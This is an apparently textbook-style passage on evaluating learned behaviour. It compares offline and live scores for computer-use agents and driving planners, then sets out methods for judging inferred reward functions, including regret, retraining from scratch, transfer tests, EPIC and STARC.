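Robot studies usually compare only a few types of model, because live runs take a lot of work. Software agents and simulated cars can do hundreds of runs unattended. Their developers often publish offline scores and live results for the same models, so readers can see when the two agree.

### Two scores from one recording

A *computer-use agent* is a model that operates a phone or computer through its screen by clicking, typing and scrolling. Evaluators usually calculate two offline scores from recordings of people doing tasks. *Step success* is the action-matching accuracy over all recorded steps. *Whole-task success* on recordings is the share of tasks in which every step matches.

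Suppose the task is to reopen the last closed browser tab. The demonstrator opens the history menu and picks the page, but the agent presses Ctrl+Shift+T. This shortcut would finish the task in one step in a live run, but it counts as an error when scored against the recording, so the agent fails the whole task. The agent must then choose its next action from the recorded screen with the history menu open, as if it had opened the menu itself. In live runs, Wang and colleagues saw one of their OpenCUA agents use the shortcut on some attempts and the menu on others.

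Yang and colleagues call this problem *partial verifiability*. If the recording is correct, an action that matches it is valid, but an action that differs from it may be valid too.

*BacktrackAgent* suggests how many successes exact matching can miss. It uses Mobile3M, a dataset that stores the page each action on a phone leads to. Over 2,689 test tasks, the agent reached the demonstration's final page in 54.1% but matched every recorded action in only 33.5%. For six other trained models, the gap between these two rates was 15 to 18 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from false successes, since an agent can make a wrong choice and still reach the right page.

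### When step scores predict live success

Wang and colleagues' AgentNetBench reduces the problem by accepting several actions at each step. They compared its scores with live success on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of a benchmark with 369 tasks. With a limit of 15 steps per task, they found a *power law*: live success is proportional to step success raised to a fixed power. This is plausible, since multiplying the accuracies of independent steps also gives a power. Their tables list both scores for five models:

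| Model | Step success on recordings | Live success, 15 steps | Live success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

The rank correlation between step success and live success at 15 steps is 0.90, but it is based on only five models. These fall into two groups, with general-purpose models near 4% and specialised agents near 27%. Any score that separated the groups would produce a strong correlation, even if it could not rank the models within each group.

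OpenCUA-7B scores higher than OpenAI's agent on the recordings but lower in live runs. At 15 steps the live difference could be noise, because OpenCUA-7B's three tests ranged from 23% to 26%, but at 100 steps the gap is nearly five points. Wang and colleagues expect their offline score to predict live success only when the step limit is low, because it measures the agent's first choice and a longer run leaves time to recover from mistakes. OpenAI's agent was also better at recognising that a task was finished, which OpenCUA-7B did only 44.3% of the time. The OpenCUA models were trained on other tasks from the dataset behind AgentNetBench, which probably helped them more on the recordings than in live runs.

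Live results are noisy too. With random sampling turned off, another OpenCUA model completed 20% of tasks on a single attempt, but 39% at least once in 16 attempts. Small differences, such as the date shown on the computer, were enough to change the outcome.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, compared recorded and live tasks in popular Chinese phone apps. They used 109 recorded tasks, averaging five steps, and kept the 86 that could be completed live:

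| Model | Step success | Whole-task success on recordings | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Multiplying the step score by itself five times predicts whole-task scores of 28%, 39% and 42%, fairly close to the recorded results. Live success was higher for all three models, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to agents going back after a wrong step.

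Only the first row compares the same model in both settings. For UItron, the live results come from a version with additional reinforcement learning, so part of its gain may come from that training. The live tasks exclude those that ran into problems such as failed logins, and GPT-4o judged whether each live run succeeded. With 86 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for UI-TARS's live result runs from 29% to 49%, so the size of its gain is very uncertain. The three models rank in the same order on all three measures. Whole-task success on recordings can therefore underestimate live success and still rank models correctly.

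In GUI-Libra, Yang and colleagues studied how training affects the correlation between agents' scores on recorded steps and on live tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to match recorded actions, and in some runs added a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They then tested saved versions of two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on recorded phone steps and on live tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it, and the rank correlation was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.53 without it.

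Without the penalty, performance on both tests fell while the training reward kept rising. This fits their argument, described earlier, for keeping a model close to its starting policy. However, the reported p-values imply only about 14 saved models in each group. Even if those models were independent, the difference between correlations of 0.89 and 0.63 would have a p-value of about 0.11. Models saved during one training run resemble each other, so the evidence for a difference is even weaker.

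The same paper's tables list both scores for 17 systems from several developers. The two scores have a rank correlation of 0.79, which is high enough to separate weak systems from strong ones. But six systems with step scores between 56.5% and 59.3% had live success rates ranging from 25.2% to 42.6%. The recorded test contains 398 steps, too few to rank systems whose step scores are that close.

Some models match considerably more recorded steps than others but complete fewer live tasks. GUI-Libra-3B matched 57.3% of recorded steps and completed 25.2% of live tasks, while GPT-5-mini, paired with a model that locates buttons on the screen, matched 52.8% of steps and completed 40.9% of tasks. GUI-Libra had trained on recordings from AndroidControl, the source of the recorded test, so it may have learned conventions that helped more on that test than in live use.

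The recorded and live tasks also need to be of the same kind. Yang and colleagues tested a supervised version of their 3B model with and without written reasoning before each action. Without the reasoning, its score rose from 32.0% to 37.1% on recorded web tasks but fell from 44.5% to 42.7% on recorded phone tasks with only a general instruction. Its success on live phone tasks also fell, from 13.0% to 8.7%. Only the recorded phone score therefore changed in the same direction as live success, although the live drop amounts to just five or so tasks.

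### Distance from the human path

Driving models usually output a planned path instead of a button press. The traditional offline measure is *average displacement error*, the mean distance between the planned positions and the human driver's positions at the same moments:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat x_t-x_t\right\rVert$$

Here x̂<sub>t</sub> is the planned position at moment t, x<sub>t</sub> is the human's position, and T is the number of moments, which usually cover a few seconds. *Final displacement error* uses only the last moment.

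Neither measure depends on what surrounds the car. A plan one metre to the left of the human's path has the same error whether that metre is empty road or contains a cyclist. A plan that waits two seconds longer at a junction can have a large error and still be safe. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also cites a small network that achieved a state-of-the-art displacement error using only the car's speed and acceleration. Like the copycat policies described earlier, it did well because a car's motion over the next few seconds usually resembles its motion over the last few.

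The nuPlan benchmark combines recordings of human driving with a simulator, and a planner's offline and live scores on it can differ widely. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) reports both on a scale from 0 to 100. Urban Driver, which learned from human driving, scored 82 offline, for closeness to the recorded paths, but 53 in live simulation. PDM-Closed scored 42 and 93, so an evaluator who relied on the offline score would have rejected the much better driver. PDM-Closed generates several paths along the lane, simulates each one briefly, and picks the one with the best combination of safety and progress, without trying to copy the human.

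A live simulation can use *replayed traffic* or *reactive traffic*. In replayed traffic, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the car sets off later than the human did, a replayed vehicle can hit it from behind, even though a real driver would have waited. Replay can also make a dangerous move look safe, because a vehicle that the tested car squeezes in front of keeps to its recorded path instead of braking or swerving. In reactive traffic, software makes the other vehicles respond to the tested car, so the result depends partly on how realistic their responses are.

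### Scoring consequences over four seconds

NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, keeps the speed of an offline test but scores the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the human path. The model receives one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along the plan while the other vehicles replay the recording. The score is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

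- NC (no at-fault collision) measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) measures whether it stays on the road.
- TTC (time to collision) measures whether it keeps a safe margin from other vehicles.
- C is comfort.
- EP (ego progress) measures how far it advances along its route.

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. A collision or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero, however close the plan is to the human's. An otherwise perfect plan that makes half the possible progress scores 0.79. The score is still offline in the sense used here, because the model never has to respond to the situation its plan creates.

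Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published NAVSIM results and compared them with results from Bench2Drive, a live benchmark with 220 short routes and reactive traffic. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. They found complete results for eight methods:

| Method | NAVSIM score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Live driving score |
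|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| *Rank correlation with live score* | *0.90* | *0.45* | *0.83* | |

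Choosing the method with the best NAVSIM score would lose about six points of live driving score, since DriveSuprim came second in live runs.

Displacement error was a much worse predictor of live scores on a partly different set of seven methods. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest live score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and live score, where −1 would be perfect, but the values they list give only −0.14. Without TCP, the worst method on both measures, those values give +0.37, meaning that methods with larger errors tended to have higher live scores.

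Progress probably predicts live results better than the collision measure partly because a car can avoid collisions by hardly moving. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on another live benchmark, HUGSIM. The driving model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, had the best collision score but completed only 22% of its routes on average. The collision scores in the table are also too close together to rank the methods well, with seven of the eight between 97.8 and 98.6. The collision measure's weak correlation with live results does not mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

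Wang and colleagues suggest that SafeDrive did worse in live runs because it was too cautious and Bench2Drive penalised it for driving slowly. Their own data fit this explanation poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which beat it in live runs. The comparison also uses a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately instead of lowering the driving score for it.

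### How much eight methods can establish

A rank correlation of 0.90 over eight methods has an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 0.98. If the correlation stayed at 0.90, raising the lower end of the interval above 0.8 would take more than 30 methods. These calculations treat the methods as independent, although developers build on each other's work.

Leaving out just one method, SafeDrive, raises the correlation for the collision measure from 0.45 to 0.67 and for progress from 0.83 to 0.89. Progress still has the higher correlation, but the gap shrinks from 0.38 to 0.22. The three weakest methods on NAVSIM are also the three weakest in live runs, but among the other five the correlation for the overall score is only 0.60. As with the computer-use agents, the score separates weak methods from strong ones better than it ranks the strongest.

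The live scores are also noisy. Most come from a single test, and repeated tests of the same model differ by about five points, so the 1.8-point gap between Hydra-MDP and WoTE, or the 2.3-point gap between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, could easily reverse.

The data also cannot show which parts of the NAVSIM formula matter. Wang and colleagues got the same correlation of 0.90 by multiplying only the collision, road and progress measures, and again by either multiplying or adding just the road and progress measures. Current methods differ little in safety margins or comfort, so they rightly don't conclude that these are irrelevant.

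### Late-2026 results in reconstructed scenes

Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot's driving model to follow a route. They tested it in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings and renders the camera views from wherever the car goes. Their main test has 433 scenes with replayed traffic. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from its route. Otherwise the score depends on the car's progress compared with the human driver's.

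One variant trained for longer on human recordings before any training in the simulator. It had the smallest displacement error in its family, but the largest increase in at-fault failures (18 more scenes) among the variants that relied more on human data. The change in its average score was within the noise, and most of these variants had only one training run, so this is only weak evidence of how often the two measures disagree.

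Gao and colleagues give a reason to expect such disagreements. In a state the human never reached, the recording describes a different position and time, with different traffic around the car. Directly imitating the human recordings of the simulator's training scenes lowered the average score by 0.071, with a 95% interval from 0.017 to 0.124. By contrast, training on corrections from states the policy had reached helped, and leaving those corrections out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117.

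NAVSIM also ranked their models differently from live simulation. DrivoR had the best NAVSIM score of six models, 93.7, but came fourth on both AlpaSim and HUGSIM. Lao Siji, the adapted openpilot model, scored only 88.5 on NAVSIM but came first on AlpaSim and nearly matched the best model on HUGSIM. Lao Siji and one other model had an advantage on AlpaSim because they had trained in it. Neither had trained on HUGSIM, however, so that advantage does not explain DrivoR's fourth place there. Gao and colleagues decline to calculate a correlation from so few models.

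The software around a model also affects live results. Lao Siji scored 0.785 when the simulator followed its plan directly, and 0.908 when a separate layer of software set the speed. When Gao and colleagues removed the part of that layer that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, along with two minor rules, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76. None of these changes would affect an offline score of the model's plan.

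### Using these scores on new models

If the purpose of a computer-use agent is to complete tasks, the evaluator should accept every valid action. Blind review of only the actions that do not match the recording takes less work than writing out the alternatives for every step. If accepting the alternatives changes the models' ranking, the original score was too strict to use for choosing between them.

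With a simulator or a store of recorded pages, the evaluator can score what an action leads to. Driving evaluations should report collisions, leaving the road and progress separately, because a car that barely moves can still get a good average score. Evaluations of office software should likewise check the final document or setting as well as the clicks. An agent that makes every change correctly but doesn't press "Save" misses only one step when scored against a recording, yet it fails the whole task in a live run.

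As with robots, the evaluator should recheck the correlation for each new family of models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite driving research at Waymo which found that offline loss predicted live failures by a power law within one family of models but not across different designs. A new training method can also change the relationship, as the models trained in AlpaSim suggest. The recheck needs several models from the new family, including some with similar offline scores, because the evaluator will use the score to choose between models like these. Pooling the new models with older ones could produce a high correlation simply because one family is better than the other, as in the AgentNetBench comparison.

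## Scoring an inferred reward function

The scores so far measure what a model does. Inverse reinforcement learning also infers what the demonstrator wants, and that inference can be wrong even if every prediction based on it is right. Suppose a demonstrator values three actions at 2, 1 and 0, and always takes the first. A learner that infers the values 2, 0 and 1 predicts every choice correctly, and a robot that acts on those values makes the same choices. But if the first action becomes unavailable, the robot takes the third, which the demonstrator values least.

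### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The agent in this example never has to choose between its second and third actions, so watching it for longer doesn't show which it prefers. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to explain why a good live run is weak evidence for an inferred reward function.

Other differences between reward functions are harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which pays the agent for entering states with a high "potential" and charges it for leaving them:

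$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Φ can be any function of the state. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait.

If Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal and there is no discounting, each step towards the goal on the grid from the first section earns one extra point, and each step away loses one. Every route from (0,0) to the goal earns ten extra points in total, so the bonus can't change which route is best. In general, the potentials along a run cancel, except those of the first and last states. The first state's potential doesn't depend on the policy, and over a long run discounting shrinks the last state's contribution towards zero.

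An evaluator can also move reward between the possible outcomes of one action. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier proof that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution. Redistribution preserves that order only while the outcome probabilities stay the same.

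A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Many methods assume *noisy rationality*, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\; e^{\beta\,Q(s,a)}$$

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a, and β measures how consistently it picks the best action. With β = 1, an agent that values its actions at 2, 1 and 0 takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A model that wrongly infers values of 2, 0 and 1 swaps the last two percentages. Top-choice accuracy is 67% either way, but the mistaken model's log loss is 0.15 nats higher, so log loss would detect the error on held-out demonstrations.

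Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a demonstrator's policy determines its reward function, up to harmless differences, if the demonstrator is noisily rational in the assumed way. The inference therefore depends on knowing how the demonstrator makes mistakes.

### Separating goals from mistakes

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour without knowing anything about its rationality. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

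For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. An observer who already knows the whole policy, and can predict every action, therefore still can't rule out a single reward function. Some of the possible explanations are absurd but very simple:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The agent earns 1 point for doing exactly what it does in each state, and is perfectly rational.
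- The agent loses 1 point for doing exactly what it does, and always picks the worst action available.

Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. A chess player who wants to win and usually finds good moves plays the same moves as one who wants to lose but usually mistakes good moves for losing ones. A helper that guesses the wrong explanation would work against the player. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

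Researchers often resolve such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function, and argue that this preference doesn't help. The absurd explanations require little more than a description of the policy, while a sensible one must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Reversing the signs of the sensible explanation's planner and reward adds only a few symbols, so the reversed version is almost as simple.

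Critics reply that nobody has shown the sensible explanation to be longer. The shortest program for human behaviour might work by storing goals and applying a flawed planner to them, in which case the sensible explanation would be among the simplest. They also point out that preferring simple theories works well in science, even though anyone can add a pointless twist to a theory without making it much longer.

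The criticism weakens the claim about absurd explanations more than the one about mirror images. When two theories make the same predictions, a scientist who only wants to predict can use either. The two chess players also make the same moves, but anyone who wants to help needs to know which one is playing, and a preference for the slightly shorter program is a weak basis for deciding that.

Both sides can accept a practical remedy: adding assumptions about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and note that people must share some, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. Asking the agent what it wants also helps, but only if we assume its answers are mostly honest and well informed. An evaluator should list these assumptions beside the score, because a good fit to behaviour does not test them.

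### Held-out actions and regret

The easiest test is to derive a policy from the inferred reward, using the assumed planner, and compute the policy's log loss on the actions in held-out demonstrations. A poor score means that the reward, the planner or both are wrong, but either can still be wrong when the score is good.

If the true reward is known, the evaluator can measure regret instead. Let J<sub>R</sub>(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward R, and let R̂ be the inferred reward. Then

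$$\text{regret}=J_R(\pi_R)-J_R(\pi_{\hat R})$$

where π<sub>R</sub> and π<sub>R̂</sub> are the best policies for the two rewards. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst possible values of J<sub>R</sub> gives the share of the available reward that the inference loses.

In practice, the evaluator has to train π<sub>R̂</sub>, and Gleave and colleagues point out that high regret may then reflect failed training rather than a bad reward. Two checks help to separate these causes. The first is to train another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm, which shows whether the algorithm can solve the task. The second is to compare π<sub>R̂</sub> with the demonstrator on the inferred reward. If π<sub>R̂</sub> earns less than the demonstrator, it has not finished learning, and if it earns more inferred reward but less true reward, it has exploited an error in the inference.

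### Training a new policy from scratch

Many methods learn a reward and a policy together, and researchers often judge the reward by how well that policy performs. But during training, the reward has to be right only in the states the policy visits, and it can keep changing to correct the policy's latest mistakes. The policy's performance can therefore depend on earlier versions of the reward as well as the final one. Freezing the final reward and training a new policy from scratch tests whether that reward is enough to describe the task.

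McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure. They learned rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, made by a program that knew the true reward, not from demonstrations. They kept the number of comparisons the same and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. More training improved the original policy but made new policies worse, so judging the rewards by the original policy would have ranked them in the wrong order.

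McKinney and colleagues suspect that the longer-trained policy produced mostly good clips, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the transition from bad behaviour to good. A new policy starts out behaving badly and needs guidance in those states. They did not find a clear effect of training time in their smaller grid environments, so the explanation may not apply everywhere.

In one of those grids, the agent earns reward for staying in an inner room. The original policy rarely left the room, so the reward model had almost no data on the squares outside and sometimes gave them high values. Some new policies went to those squares and earned almost nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward models reduced these false high values, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The averaging barely affected the original policies, so an evaluator who tested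 only those policies would have missed the benefit.

Rewards inferred from demonstrations can fail in the same way. Gleave and colleagues used *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the imitator's and derives a reward from the classifier. In a maze where training on the true reward gives an average return of −5.2, the policies trained alongside two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the same rewards scored −27 and −31.

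### Arctic ships that never arrive

*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, August 2026) ran several of these tests on real behaviour, using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. The study divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide and treated each move to a neighbouring cell as an action. The test ships did not appear in the training data.

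The table gives the log loss on the test ships' moves, and how often a new policy trained on the frozen reward reached its destination:

| Reward model | Log loss (nats) | New policy reaches destination |
|---|---|---|
| None, random moves | 1.90 | 9% |
| Linear | 1.76 | 17.5%, after a peak of 38.5% |
| Nonlinear | 1.49 | 59% |
| Nonlinear, adapted to each ship | 1.62 | 59% |
| Nonlinear, with a separate shaping term | 1.43 | 81% |
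| Original code for the ship-adapted method | 1.29 | 35% |

The model with the best predictions ranked fourth of five when used to train a new policy, and its results varied widely between random seeds. Separating out the shaping term probably helped because the new policy then trained only on the part of the reward meant to describe the task.

The linear reward shows why an evaluator should look at the whole training curve. Goal-reaching rose to 0.385, then fell to 0.175 as the new policy learned to loiter in high-reward areas, which earned more than reaching port. Stopping training at the peak, or reporting the best saved version, would have made the reward look more than twice as good. The decline also shows that the problem was the reward, because optimising it better led to worse results.

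Comparing complete routes gave yet another ranking. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues planned routes directly with each reward. The linear reward produced the most realistic ones, about 46 km from the real routes at the farthest point and 77% as long. Two of the nonlinear rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. But in the study's example routes, the linear reward's ships followed the right corridor without ever reaching port, so a route could be close to the real one without completing the voyage.

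The policy trained alongside the ship-adapted reward reached its destination in only 4% of runs, while new policies trained on the frozen reward did so in 59%. This is the reverse of the failure in HalfCheetah, so a policy trained alongside a reward can make that reward look either better or worse than it is.

Adapting the reward to each ship, using records of its other voyages, made predictions worse and did not help new policies. Ships behaved differently from one another mostly because they sailed different routes, so the differences weren't evidence of different goals.

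These experiments had no known true reward, and reaching port is only part of what a ship's operator wants. Even the reward that scored 81% might undervalue avoiding ice or saving fuel. The results also come from one training algorithm with three random seeds.

### Transfer to a changed environment

A reward that produces good policies in the original environment may still contain wrong trade-offs that matter only in other environments. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two rewards on a small grid. One penalises falling off a cliff, and the other only rewards a path near it. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards lead to the same route. If it sometimes slips, an agent trained with the cliff penalty keeps further from the edge.

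To test transfer, the evaluator keeps the inferred reward fixed, changes the environment, trains a new policy there on that reward and measures the policy's regret under the true reward. The changes should force choices the demonstrator never faced. In the three-action example, removing the third action instead of the first would not expose the error.

The choice of environments matters in collecting demonstrations too. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from November 2026, let the learner choose where to watch the demonstrator. They score the resulting reward by its regret in the worst environment:

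$$\max_{P}\;\Bigl[V_P(\pi_{P,R})-V_P(\pi_{P,\hat R})\Bigr]$$

P ranges over the environments. V<sub>P</sub> is the value of a policy in environment P under the true reward, plus a bonus for randomness that matches the noisily rational demonstrator. An average over environments would hide a reward that works in most of them but fails badly in one.

Their learner first watches demonstrations in each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the demonstrator's choices would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This version often picked mazes in which every goal was out of reach, where the demonstrator's random wandering showed that it valued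 all the other squares equally.

Villin and colleagues also tested rewards on 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set:

| Method | Training environments all differ about equally | Some differ much more than others |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.9 | 13.6 |
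| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice gave a clear advantage only when the training environments differed unevenly. The last two rows show that the usual argument for inferring rewards doesn't always hold. The inferred reward transferred worse than a cloned policy when the learner had seen the demonstrator in only one environment, and better only after it had seen the demonstrator in several.

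Villin and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. An additional error can remain in new environments that involve trade-offs none of the training environments revealed. They assume that the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is and which features the reward depends on. The experiments used small environments where exact calculation was possible, so they don't show whether the method works for robots with cameras.

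Other agents can be part of the environment too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, October 2026) considers rangers who want to predict where poachers will go. Suppose the rangers always patrol the north and the poachers always hunt in the south. The poachers may prefer the animals there, or they may be avoiding the patrol. Watching them for longer under the same patrol can't show which, but moving the patrol can. The paper proves that in some games no amount of data from one fixed pair of policies is enough to choose a good strategy. If the observer varies its own policy to learn more, its loss can shrink roughly with the square root of the number of interactions, which is close to the best possible rate in the hardest games.

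### EPIC: comparing two rewards without training a policy

Training a policy for every test is slow, and each test covers only the environments the evaluator chose. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the inferred reward directly with the true one. Their measure, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes potential shaping from both rewards and then correlates the results.

The first step, *canonicalisation*, replaces R with

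$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws. To see why this removes shaping, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and let m be the average of Φ. The four terms then change by

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),\quad \gamma^2m-\gamma\Phi(s'),\quad \Phi(s)-\gamma m,\quad \gamma m-\gamma^2m$$

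and these add up to zero. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form.

The second step draws a sample of transitions and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. This correlation ignores scale. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

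A small distance limits the regret of acting on the inferred reward:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

‖R‖<sub>2</sub> measures the size of the true reward. K measures how well the sampled transitions cover those that the two best policies would make. K is at least 1, and a uniform sample in an environment with 100 states and four actions only guarantees that it is at most 40,000. The bound is therefore loose. Even with K = 1 and a true reward of +1 or −1 at every step, it is useful only if the distance is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above 0.97. Its main advantage is that it also applies to environments with different dynamics, as long as the sample covers the transitions that the best policies would make there.

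In experiments, EPIC was more informative than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards in a maze and trained new policies on each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also built a fifth reward, Mirage, that equals the true one except for a false goal in a place that is hard to reach. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | EPIC, random runs | EPIC, random and expert runs | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
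|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC correctly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and this result held in the changed maze. But when the transitions came only from random runs, which almost never reached the false goal, Mirage looked like the best reward in the table after the true one. Using only expert runs was even more misleading, putting Mirage at a distance of just 0.00005 from the true reward. Combining the two kinds of run revealed Mirage's flaw, because the expert moves led around the wall and the random ones strayed from the usual path. Evaluators should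 therefore sample transitions broadly, not only from demonstrations.

### STARC: a distance tied to the available reward

One of Skalse and colleagues' two main criticisms of EPIC is that its regret bound depends on the size of the reward function instead of how much reward the agent can gain or lose. Suppose two reward functions both assign enormous values to transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room, and small values to everything the robot can do. They could match on the impossible transitions but differ on every real choice. Their EPIC distance would then be close to zero if the comparison included the impossible transitions, yet acting on the wrong reward function could lose all the available reward.

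The other criticism is that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy in the same order. A large distance therefore doesn't guarantee that two rewards rank policies differently.

Their alternative, *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), takes the environment's dynamics into account. The evaluator picks a fixed reference policy π, such as acting at random, and canonicalises each reward by calculating

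$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\bigl[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr]-V^\pi(s)$$

V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the total reward that the reference policy can expect from state s. The result is how much better action a is than the reference policy's average choice. This removes both shaping and redistribution between outcomes. The evaluator then *normalises* each reward by dividing by its length, which removes scale, and measures the distance:

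$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\left\lVert\frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Skalse and colleagues allow other choices at each step, and some versions omit the factor of one half.

The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise it limits the harm from both sides. Consider someone who switches from policy π<sub>1</sub> to policy π<sub>2</sub> because the inferred reward R<sub>2</sub> rates π<sub>2</sub> at least as highly. Under the true reward R<sub>1</sub>, the worst such switch loses an amount between

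$$L\cdot d\cdot\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad U\cdot d\cdot\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)$$

L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two rewards. Any other measure with both guarantees can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

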